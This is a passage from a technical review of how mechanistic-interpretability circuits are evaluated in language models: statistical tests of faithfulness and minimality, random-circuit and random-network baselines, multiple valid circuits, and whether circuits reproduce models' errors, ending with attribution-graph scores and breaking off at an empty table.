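For behaviour preservation, "about equally likely" means that the circuit outscores the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. The IOI circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, and the other three circuits did so on 3% to 10%. The test ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails, but one that is far too strong on half the prompts and far too weak on the rest passes.

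To test localisation, Shi and colleagues measured how closely the scores of the model without the circuit tracked those of the full model. They then shuffled the full model's scores among the prompts many times and measured again each time. If the relationship in the unshuffled scores is stronger than in nearly all the shuffled ones, some information about the task must remain outside the circuit.

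Removing any edge changes the score a little, so the minimality test needs a baseline for how much removing an irrelevant edge changes it. Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the newly added edges, and recorded the change in score. They repeated this 10,000 times for the IOI and greater-than circuits. An edge counts as unnecessary if removing it does not change the score significantly more than these random removals did, after correcting for testing many edges at once.

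Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the greater-than circuit's did not make either circuit less faithful. The Docstring result is unclear because the main results list the circuit as minimal, but according to an appendix, fewer than half of its edges stand out from random edges.

In all three tests the null hypothesis favours the circuit, so a circuit passes unless there is enough evidence against it. With few prompts, a poor circuit could easily pass, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often this happens. Investigators often have few examples of a failure, so they should not treat a pass on these tests as proof that the circuit is good.

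### Random circuits

Two further tests by Shi and colleagues require a circuit to beat random circuits. For faithfulness, the null hypothesis is that the circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits. They drew 100 random circuits at each of several sizes. The induction and Docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the model's edges. The IOI and greater-than circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the edges.

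Beating much larger random circuits is less impressive than it sounds. If a behaviour needs 50 particular edges, a random circuit that keeps each edge with a probability of 90% will contain all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Almost any circuit with the right parts will therefore beat such random circuits, even if it has many useless edges or lacks a few useful ones.

Random circuits of equal size are the more common baseline. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit beats all 100. A circuit for a failure should pass this test easily, and one that doesn't is hardly worth interpreting.

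The removal version compares the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating a random circuit of equal size. Ablating each of the four circuits did more damage than ablating random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. This was no longer true for Docstring when the random circuits could be drawn from the whole model, including the tested circuit.

For IOI and greater-than, ablating the entire model surprisingly did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. Shi and colleagues had replaced activations with those from another prompt. Replacing every activation gives the model's normal output for that other prompt. Replacing only some of them mixes the two prompts, which may produce something further from the original output than the other prompt's normal output is. The pattern disappeared with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing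 a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

### Random networks

Comparisons with random circuits test the choice of components within a trained model. One can also randomise the model itself to test whether the method returns an explanation when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time did not correct for running many tests, so it found parts of the fish's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

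The equivalent check for a neural network is to randomise the weights, run the whole analysis again, and record the score. After doing this for B random networks, one calculates:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

A small p means the method rarely scores this well on a network that has learned nothing. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

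*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses randomised models to test probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information out of a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older Google language model, identified whether a film review was positive far more accurately than chance. But none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. Random layers preserve much of the information in the words, so above-chance accuracy showed little about what BERT had learned.

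These experiments do not cover circuits, for which the paper cites other studies, including one in which Sutter and colleagues found perfect alignments in untrained models. The test also needs adapting before anyone can use it on a failure, because a random network has no particular preference for the wrong answer. The denominator of F will therefore be close to zero and the score will be meaningless.

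The paper lists less drastic alternatives, such as randomising only some layers, using a partly trained copy of the model, or shuffling labels. Shuffling labels looks the most useful for studying failures. The investigator would sort a mix of failing and successful prompts into arbitrary groups and search for a circuit for each group. If these circuits score as well as the one for the failure, the investigator has not found anything specific to the failure.

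### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit can beat every random baseline even when other circuits do equally well. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if ideal data would determine its value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, using networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

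Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in the network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. When they interpreted the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, such as AND or OR, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit also gave many explanations. They tested only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to align one or the other with the network, all with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

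As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because this left less spare capacity. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones also had many circuits, with 3,209 valid ones in its last few layers alone.

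These counts probably exaggerate the number of truly competing circuits. An exhaustive search counts the whole network as a circuit, along with any circuit that adds idle parts to a smaller one. XOR also has only four inputs and a yes-or-no output, so it is easy to match. Requiring a circuit to match a language model's full distribution over its vocabulary, on thousands of prompts, would rule out far more candidates. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why.

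Choosing the simplest circuit does not always leave a single answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves this with the smallest OR gate, in which components A and B both copy the input. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all match the model perfectly. {A} and {B} tie for smallest, and no fair rule can choose between them because the two components are interchangeable.

More interventions can distinguish these circuits. If the input is false and the researcher forces A to be true, the model outputs true. The circuit {B} does not contain A, so it wrongly predicts false. {A} fails in the same way when the researcher forces B to be true. Only {A, B} predicts every result. Adding interventions can only shrink the set of circuits that match the model perfectly. In a large model, it is hard to know which interventions will separate the remaining candidates, especially if a route is active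 only in certain contexts.

### Whether different circuits are rival explanations

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines the question in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In its copying task, the model reads a list of words, then some distracting words, then the start of the list again, and must supply the next word. The researchers ran the same search on four sets of words, from rare to very common, and on a mixture, and repeated each search three times with fresh samples.

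In the largest model, two circuits from equally common words shared on average only 38.5% of their combined edges, barely more than the 36.6% for words of different frequency. Someone who compared just one circuit for rare words with one for common words could easily have concluded that the model uses two mechanisms.

To test whether the edges found for only one condition were specialised, the researchers started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added those found for just one. Specialised edges should have helped mostly on the words they came from, but the improvement on other words was 81% to 97% as large. In the four models with more than 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. The paper concludes that the search picks somewhat arbitrarily from many interchangeable circuits.

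A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test can detect a difference when one exists. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to follow one rule after one cue and a different rule after another cue, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. Their method correctly detected two mechanisms.

The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable, however. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on more common words, while those found with more common words scored 72% on rarer ones. The paper attributes the gap to the second group of circuits being smaller. The study could also miss advantages below roughly 1 to 3 percentage points, and it did not test for specialisation at particular token positions or inside a component.

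Rai and colleagues found that circuits for variants of one task are not always interchangeable. If two teams propose different circuits for the same failure, the first step is to run each circuit on the other team's prompts. If both still reproduce the failure, the teams may have found the same mechanism, or two different mechanisms that can each produce it.

Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that uniqueness doesn't matter. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the model will do and helps people control it, even if another explanation would do both equally well. They note that physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different entities but make identical predictions.

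This is a good reply for someone who only wants to predict the failure, but a weaker one for someone who wants to prevent it, because circuits that are equivalent in one test can differ in another. In the OR gate, {A} and {B} predict the output equally well until an engineer disables one of the components. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of circuits that fit the evidence, which here would mean saying that either component alone is enough to produce the output.

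Repeated searches help to find that set, but how to combine their results depends on the purpose. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests keeping the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. This is sensible when the goal is a compact circuit that reproduces the behaviour. But if each run picks one of an OR gate's two routes at random, a majority vote over three runs will always keep one route and discard the other. An engineer planning a repair should therefore also test the routes that only one run selected.

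## Whether circuits reproduce a model's errors

A circuit for a task that the model nearly always gets right can be a poor guide to its mistakes, partly because researchers often study only prompts the model answers correctly, which reduces noise. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports a faithfulness of 0.96 for an arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B, but the researchers found and tested the circuit only on problems the model solved. Their measure also tracks the right answer's logit, so even on a problem the model got wrong, it would measure how well the circuit supports the right answer, not the mistake.

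Averaging can also hide a circuit's failure to reproduce errors. Suppose a model gets 1% of its prompts wrong. On the other 99%, the model and the circuit both favour the right answer by 3.5 logits. On the failing prompts, the model favours the wrong answer by 0.5, while the circuit favours the right answer by 1.5. The circuit reproduces none of the model's mistakes, yet its average logit difference is 3.48 and the model's is 3.46. If the empty model favours neither answer, F is 1.01.

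### Correct agreement and error agreement

Zhang and colleagues split the prompts into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong, and score the circuit separately on each group. For each prompt, they fix a list of candidate answers and count the one with the highest logit as the model's choice. For indirect object identification (IOI), the candidates are the two names.

correct agreement = share of the model's right answers on which the circuit makes the same choice

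error agreement = share of the model's wrong answers on which the circuit makes the same wrong choice

gap = correct agreement − error agreement

A circuit that solves the task perfectly has a correct agreement of 100% and an error agreement of 0%. Guessing at random between two names gives about 50% on both, so a circuit whose error agreement on IOI is far below 50% tends to correct the model's mistakes. On a task with 14 candidates, random guessing would match about 7% of the errors.

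### High faithfulness with few of the errors

Zhang and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and task. They used IOI, the Docstring task, subtraction, and the easier and harder science questions of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC).

| Task | Model | Test prompts | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 100,000 | 884 |
| Docstring | Four-layer attention-only model | 10,000 | 3,536 |
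| ARC, easier | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,188 | 91 |
| ARC, easier | Gemma-2 2B | 1,188 | 261 |
| ARC, harder | Llama 3.1 8B | 586 | 122 |
| ARC, harder | Gemma-2 2B | 586 | 237 |
| ARC, harder | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 586 | 271 |
| Subtraction | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 56 |

For indirect object identification (IOI), the circuits were run on all 884 errors and a sample of 10,000 correct answers, and the results were then weighted to match the full set.

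They tested the published, manually found circuits for IOI and Docstring alongside circuits from automatic searches. ACDC removes edges one at a time as long as the output hardly changes, EAP-IG ranks edges using gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep. On these two tasks, all the searches tried to match the model's whole output distribution, including on prompts it got wrong, so nothing in their objective rewarded right answers as such. These are the results with mean ablation:

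| Circuit | F | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, manual (26 heads) | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI, ACDC (402 edges) | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| IOI, EAP-IG (6,498 edges) | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| IOI, Edge Pruning (256–268 edges) | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Docstring, manual (8 heads) | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring, ACDC (52 edges) | 0.990 | 74.8% | 37.2% |
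| Docstring, ACDC (129 edges) | 0.729 | 67.7% | 53.3% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG (500 edges) | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% |

The manual IOI circuit has an F of 0.956 but reproduces only 15.2% of the model's errors. On the rest, it picks the right name. Because errors are so rare, the circuit still agrees with the model on 98.8% of all prompts, so neither F nor the overall agreement rate would reveal this mismatch.

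The Docstring circuit from EAP-IG is an exception. It reproduces 69.4% of the errors, slightly more than the 65.6% of right answers it reproduces, and with 14 candidates that can't be luck. It also has the lowest F of the four Docstring circuits, and ranking the four by error agreement gives the reverse of their order by F. The two with an F closest to 1 reproduce the fewest errors, though four circuits are too few to establish a rule.

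These results also depend on the type of ablation. Replacing activations with those from another prompt, instead of an average, raises the manual IOI circuit's error agreement to 40.6% but lowers its correct agreement to 91.2% and its F to 0.644. Optimal ablation lowers its error agreement to 10.0%. The highest error agreement for any IOI circuit is 51.4%, from EAP-IG with activations from another prompt, which is about what a coin toss would achieve.

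The gap between correct agreement and error agreement can shrink because the circuit gets worse at matching the model's correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues tested the manual Docstring circuit using activations from another prompt instead of averages, the gap shrank from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points, mostly because correct agreement fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. Error agreement rose only from 35.8% to 38.9%.

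### Rare errors and narrow margins

Circuits can match a model's wrong answers less often than its right ones even when the search data contain many errors. On the harder ARC questions, Gemma-2 2B got 38.4% of the search examples wrong, and a circuit with 1% of the model's edges matched 80.3% of the right answers but 54.4% of the wrong ones. Errors were much rarer in the IOI search, where the model got 135 of 13,000 prompts wrong, so a lack of errors could have contributed to the gap there.

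Giving errors more weight in the search helps the circuit reproduce more of them, but it then reproduces fewer of the model's correct answers. In a separate experiment with ACDC on IOI, Zhang and colleagues weighted errors to make up half of the search's total loss. Error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Over the 100,000 test prompts, the circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct answers. Searching with 500 different errors and 500 correct answers gave similar results, with 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement.

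Another possibility is that when the model makes a mistake, it only slightly prefers the wrong answer. Even a small disturbance could then flip its choice, and ablating most of the model is a large one. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that had nearly the same gap between the model's top two candidates, to within 0.1 logits.

The fragility of close answers explains some of the gap on ARC. For Llama 3.1 8B on the harder questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of all the model's correct answers but only 46.7% of those that were as close as the errors, below its 54.9% on the errors themselves. Fragility explains almost none of the gap for the manual IOI circuit, which matched 94.9% of the close correct answers and 14.8% of the errors paired with them. This circuit nearly always gives the correct name, whereas fragility would make it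 turn correct answers into wrong ones about as often as the reverse. It must therefore lack something that pushes the model towards the wrong name.

Adding a constant to the wrong name's logit crudely imitates a push toward the wrong name, and it proved an important control. Taking the replacement activations from prompts the model got wrong raised error agreement on IOI, but adding a constant reproduced at least as many errors with about the same loss of correct agreement. The higher error agreement was therefore not evidence that the circuit had captured the cause of the errors.

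### How ablation can protect a circuit from mistakes

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that a circuit can do better than the model it came from. Like Wang and colleagues, they made the IOI task harder by repeating the right name as well as the wrong one. They inserted "Mary was happy" between the two mentions of John. The published algorithm discards the repeated name, so it should fail when both names are repeated. In another version, the right name appears three times.

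| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Right name twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Right name three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The extra mentions of "Mary", the right name, weaken the model's preference for it, but with three mentions the circuit's preference is as strong as ever. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the circuit, the heads that detect repeated names receive information only from the second "John", because the original researchers had found the paths from other words unimportant on ordinary prompts. Mean ablation blocks those other paths, so the circuit never detects that "Mary" is repeated too. It always suppresses "John", the wrong answer, which leaves "Mary". In the full model, one of the heads involved divides its attention between the second "John" and the second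 "Mary".

The ablation removes the interference that makes the task hard for the model. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the harder prompts, they found all the same heads, with additional connections from the extra words, so the original circuit had the right heads but lacked some of their inputs.

### Restoring the missing heads

In their case study, Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the model's natural errors on ordinary IOI prompts. They started from the manual circuit and searched 3,574 candidates for ones to restore, where each candidate was an attention head at a particular position in the sentence. The search rewarded error agreement and penalised both extra heads and any loss of correct agreement beyond half a percentage point. It selected 63 candidates to add to the 26 heads already in the circuit.

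They then tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong.

| Circuit | Error agreement | Correct agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Manual circuit | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| With 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |
| With random additions of the same structure | 17.3–41.3% (median 29.3%) | – |
| With a constant added to the wrong name's logit | 20.4% | 98.9% |

For the same loss of right answers, the constant reproduces few errors, so the added heads do more than bias the circuit towards the wrong name. The typical random set of heads doubled error agreement, which suggests that many of the omitted heads influence the model's mistakes. The selected heads still did far better than any random set.

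The additions also helped when the ablation method was changed to use activations from another prompt, raising error agreement from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%. On a further 5,200 prompts with mean ablation, however, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point drop the search was supposed to allow. The enlarged circuit also has more than three times as many parts, so it is a much less compact explanation.

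The manual circuit reproduced 32 of the 225 errors, and the enlarged circuit reproduced 169. Zhang and colleagues studied the 137 errors that only the enlarged circuit reproduced and found two ways the restored heads produce them. Both work through the name movers, which select a name by matching a query from the end of the sentence with a key from each name.

More often, the restored heads cause the error by changing the name movers' queries. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly answers "Courtney". The circuit's inhibition heads normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The restored heads add information about the object, here the bone, which changes the inhibition heads' output, so the name movers attend more to "Courtney". Copying only this changed output into the manual circuit made it give the wrong name on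 120 of the 137 prompts.

To check the role of the object, the researchers replaced the information that the restored heads took from the object's position with the corresponding information for "snack", without changing the prompt. This corrected the answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the test but held the inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through the inhibition heads, though the test doesn't show which property of the object matters. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had already suspected that the object matters after the circuit did badly on kisses and necklaces.

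The other route changes the keys. Five heads in the first layer alter how the model represents the right name, so ordinary name movers retrieve it less and the negative heads, which lower its logit, retrieve it more. Copying the altered keys at the right name's position into the manual circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while copying the keys at other positions reproduced none.

Inside the manual circuit, the first route is enough to produce 53% of GPT-2 small's 225 errors, and the second is enough to produce 16%. The higher figures of 88% and 26% are shares of only 137 errors, because they leave out the 32 that the manual circuit already reproduced and the 56 that even the enlarged circuit missed. The counts for the two routes add up to 155, so at least 18 of the 137 errors can arise by either route. None of these percentages shows how much of the full model's failure a route explains,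 because most other heads were ablated in these tests. In the full model, those heads may strengthen or oppose either route.

### What Zhang and colleagues recommend

Zhang and colleagues recommend that, before testing any circuit, researchers divide the prompts by whether the model gets them right, and keep that division for every circuit, size and ablation. They also recommend reporting correct agreement, error agreement, the gap between the two, and the number of prompts in each group. If a search can produce circuits of several sizes, they advise plotting both kinds of agreement against size, since a single size may be unrepresentative.

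They also suggest recording how often the circuit gives any wrong answer on inputs the model gets wrong. If the right answer is A and the model answers B, a circuit that answers C is also wrong, but makes a different error. Subtracting error agreement from this rate gives the share of the model's errors on which the circuit makes a different one. With only two candidate answers, the two rates are identical.

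They call error agreement a necessary but not sufficient test of whether a circuit explains the model's behaviour. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) gives a reason for caution when there are few errors to test. A circuit can compute something very different from the model and happen to give the same output on one prompt, just as two different curves can cross at a point. Adding edges may then make the circuit disagree with the model on that prompt, even though it becomes more like the model overall. Matching one wrong answer is therefore weak evidence, particularly when only two answers are possible.

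### Features that mark failures

Another way to study a model's errors is to look for internal activity that differs between failures and successes. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, did this for GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts. They examined 24,576 features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's residual stream just before one of its middle layers.

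GPT-2 small got 61 of the 300 wrong, a far higher rate than in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but the two studies scored answers differently. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model continue the sentence freely and required the first word to be the right name, so an answer like "the" counted as a failure. Zhang and colleagues only checked which of the two names had the higher logit. The two sets of errors are therefore not the same.

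One feature stood out, with an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. The difference was 2.93 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and researchers usually call 0.8 large. An automatic labelling system had described the feature as responding to cryptographic keys, but on these prompts it responded almost exclusively to sentences in which someone gave someone else "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about keys and on only 19 of the other 255.

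When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated the feature, accuracy on the 45 sentences did not recover, going from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two. This result does not support the explanation suggested above, that the word "keys" activates a concept from cryptography that disrupts the choice of name.

They then repeated the study with five random seeds, each giving a different sample of prompts. In every run, the model failed on 75.0% to 93.3% of the sentences about keys, so the effect of the word is real. The cryptography feature had the largest d in only one run, and three other features ranked first in the other four. Many features evidently carry the information that the sentence is about keys, and which one ranks highest depends partly on chance.

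The ablation rules out only the simplest account, since several features together, or something in an earlier layer, could still cause the failures. Without the sentences about keys, 19 failures remained, and the largest d among the features fell to about 1.40. So even a complete explanation of the keys effect would have covered at most 42 of the 61 failures.

Patterns of activity can help detect errors without explaining them. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to recognise faulty steps in Llama 3.1 8B's written reasoning. The classifier used the shape of a graph, drawn for each step, of the influences between the model's features. On arithmetic, it gave a randomly chosen faulty step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best method that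 did not use the graphs. When set to catch 95% of the errors, it also flagged 37% of the correct steps. Zhao and colleagues corrected some errors by changing single features, which is the causal test that the cryptography feature failed. However, the 92% figure measures only how well the classifier detects errors, so it does not show how many of them those features cause.

### Explanations of particular failures

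Some circuits found using only a model's correct answers also explain its errors. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied how four small language models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, check arithmetic. The models read a worked solution such as "5 + 8 = 16. So, Jane has 13 apples in total" and had to judge whether it was valid. Using only prompts that the models classified correctly, the researchers found circuits that had a faithfulness of 99% to 101% and contained less than 0.1% of the edges.

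The circuits relied on what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, which check whether the two stated results match. A model that checks only this should accept a solution that makes the same mistake twice, like "5 + 8 = 16. So, Jane has 16 apples in total", and the four models often did. The researchers paired each such solution with a correct one and counted a pair as right only if the model judged both correctly. The models got between 3% and 41% of the pairs right, although all of them could work out 5 + 8 perfectly when asked to complete the sum.

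The models seem to check too early, in the middle layers, before the later layers have finished the addition. When the researchers took the activations from layer 22 of one Qwen model and added them to layer 1, its accuracy on these pairs rose from about 12% to roughly 93%, which would repair about nine-tenths of the failures. The gain for the Llama model was much smaller. Changing six consistency heads in the Qwen model also improved its accuracy greatly, but the researchers amplified the replacement attention patterns about threefold, so this may overstate the heads' normal influence. Both experiments measure how well an intervention repairs failures. Measuring error agreement would require running the circuit alone on the repeated mistakes and counting how often it also accepts them.

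The circuit is informative here because the failure and the successes come from the same rule, comparing two numbers, which is a good check unless both are wrong. The IOI errors are different because they depend on inputs that the published circuit leaves out.

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose another rule that explains both right and wrong answers. A language model writes a sum from left to right, so it has to choose the first digit before working out the carries. According to the paper, models look only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, so whether to carry 1 depends on the last digits, which the rule ignores. The model therefore has to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

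When two numbers are added, the rule fails to determine the first digit only if the middle digits add up to 9, and a guess is then right half the time. There are 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18, so Baeumel and colleagues predict that the first digit will be right 18.5 / 19 = 97.4% of the time. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. The close match is partly luck, because the 19 sums are not equally common. Ten of the hundred possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so with random digits the rule would give the right first digit about 95% of the time.

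Better evidence comes from which problems the models get wrong. Baeumel and colleagues made five sets of 100 problems with different patterns of carrying. Both models did poorly on the first digit in the two sets where the middle digits add to 9, and well in the other three. The rule also predicts which wrong answer a model will give, because a wrong guess about the carry makes the first digit off by one. But this evidence comes from the models' answers and from probes, so it doesn't identify a circuit that implements the rule.

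Nikankin and colleagues offer a less specific explanation of arithmetic errors. They argue that models do arithmetic with many simple rules of thumb, each carried out by individual neurons. One neuron, for example, raises the logits of all numbers from 150 to 180 when the answer to a subtraction lies in that range. Enough of these small increases together usually give the right answer the highest logit.

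Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, so a shortage of them did not cause the failures. But the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on average for those problems. The researchers conclude that this is the main reason for the failures, but they don't report what share of the errors it explains. That share can't be worked out from a slight difference between averages, which also doesn't explain why the model chose one wrong number over another.

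*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) reports the share of a model's failures that changing certain neurons corrects. It examines problems that a Llama model solves in one format, such as Python code or a word problem, but gets wrong as a plain arithmetic expression. The researchers took the neurons that matter for arithmetic in every format and copied their activations from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama 3 8B, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

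Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same neurons in both formats and that they are merely in the wrong state when it fails. The result fits that account, but it covers only problems that the model can solve in some other format. The neurons are also in the later layers, at about the depth where a simple probe can first read the answer from the activations. Copying their activations from a successful run may therefore do little more than insert the right answer, whatever caused the mistake earlier. One could learn more about the errors by copying the activations from the failed run into the successful one and counting how often the model then gives the same wrong number.

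## Scores for explanations built from learned features

Researchers can find that an attention head or MLP layer matters without learning which concept it carries, and even a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers who study large models therefore often replace the neurons with learned features, which a second network extracts from the model's activations. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept, and only a few features are active on any token.

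A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, whereas the sparse autoencoders behind Hanna and Mueller's circuits re-express activations. Because a transcoder imitates a step of the computation, it is easier to trace how one feature affects another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

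Learned features do not reproduce a model's activations exactly. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku and still had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. An explanation built from features can fall short because the circuit omits features that matter or because the features miss part of what the model does. Adding more of the existing features to the circuit helps only with the first problem.

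### How an attribution graph is built

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They substitute these features for the MLPs to build a replacement model. They tested a replacement for a small 18-layer model on prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's only about half the time, because small errors in early layers compound in later ones.

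To study a single prompt more closely, they build a local replacement model and draw an attribution graph from it:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and the output of every MLP.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features. At each layer and token position, add an error node, which supplies the difference between the MLP's real output and the features' reconstruction.
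3. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values. The input to each feature is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
4. Draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the model's likeliest next tokens. Each edge's weight is the direct contribution of one node to another.
5. Prune the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

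The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on the prompt it was built for, however poor the features are, because the error nodes add back whatever the features miss. Matching the output is therefore no evidence for the explanation. A useful score measures how much of the output depends on the error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation.

Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the model attended to that token because it also followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this omission made their graphs essentially useless. A graph would also miss the main cause of Haiku's wrong answers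 under a harmful statement, described earlier, because that failure came from where the heads attended. The scores below do not penalise this omission, since they treat only error nodes as unexplained.

Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes. By default it keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, a threshold that Ameisen and colleagues call arbitrary.

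### The two graph scores

Both scores start by converting the edges into shares. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, set out the calculation. For each node, take the absolute values of its incoming edges and divide them by their total, so that the shares add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and one node's influence on another is the sum over all the paths between them. Written as a matrix of shares S, the influences are:

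B = S + S² + S³ + …

The two scores are then:

replacement score = total influence of the prompt's tokens on the answer

completeness score = Σ B(v)f(v) / Σ B(v)

Here B(v) is the influence of node v on the answer, and f(v) is the share of v's input that does not come from error nodes. The completeness sums cover the active features and the answer, which has a weight of 1.

The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the answer traces back to the prompt without passing through an error node. The completeness score gives partial credit because it is based only on the immediate inputs of each important node, regardless of whether the whole path avoids error nodes.

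Take an invented case in which a model wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Its graph has one relevant token, two features and some error nodes:

| Receiving node | From the token | From "Australia" | From "say Sydney" | From error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Australia" feature | 4 | – | – | 1 |
| "Say Sydney" feature | – | 3 | – | 1 |
| Logit of "Sydney" | – | −2 | 6 | 2 |

The absolute values of the logit's inputs add up to 10, so "say Sydney" has an influence of 0.6. The "Australia" feature has a direct influence of 0.2 and an indirect one of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, making 0.65. The token supplies 80% of that feature's input, so:

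replacement = 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.65 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.65) = 0.79

A completeness of 0.79 sounds like a nearly finished explanation, but 48% of the influence on the answer originates in error nodes.

The absolute values can also mislead. The "Australia" feature directly lowers the logit of "Sydney" by 2, which counts as much influence as raising it by 2. With the signs kept, the token contributes 3.6 through "say Sydney" and −1.6 through the direct edge, a total of 2.0. This is only a third of the logit, which is 6, although the replacement score is 0.52. Neither score is a share of the failure in the sense that F is.

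The word "completeness" is misleading here, because the graph score does not measure completeness under knockouts. The graph normally shows only active features, so it omits dormant backups. A graph could have a completeness score of 1 even if the failure would persist after the graph's main features were removed.

### Published graph scores

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the scores with one prompt and compare a cross-layer transcoder with a set of transcoders, one for each layer. The cross-layer transcoder and the set each have 10 million features.

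| Features | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
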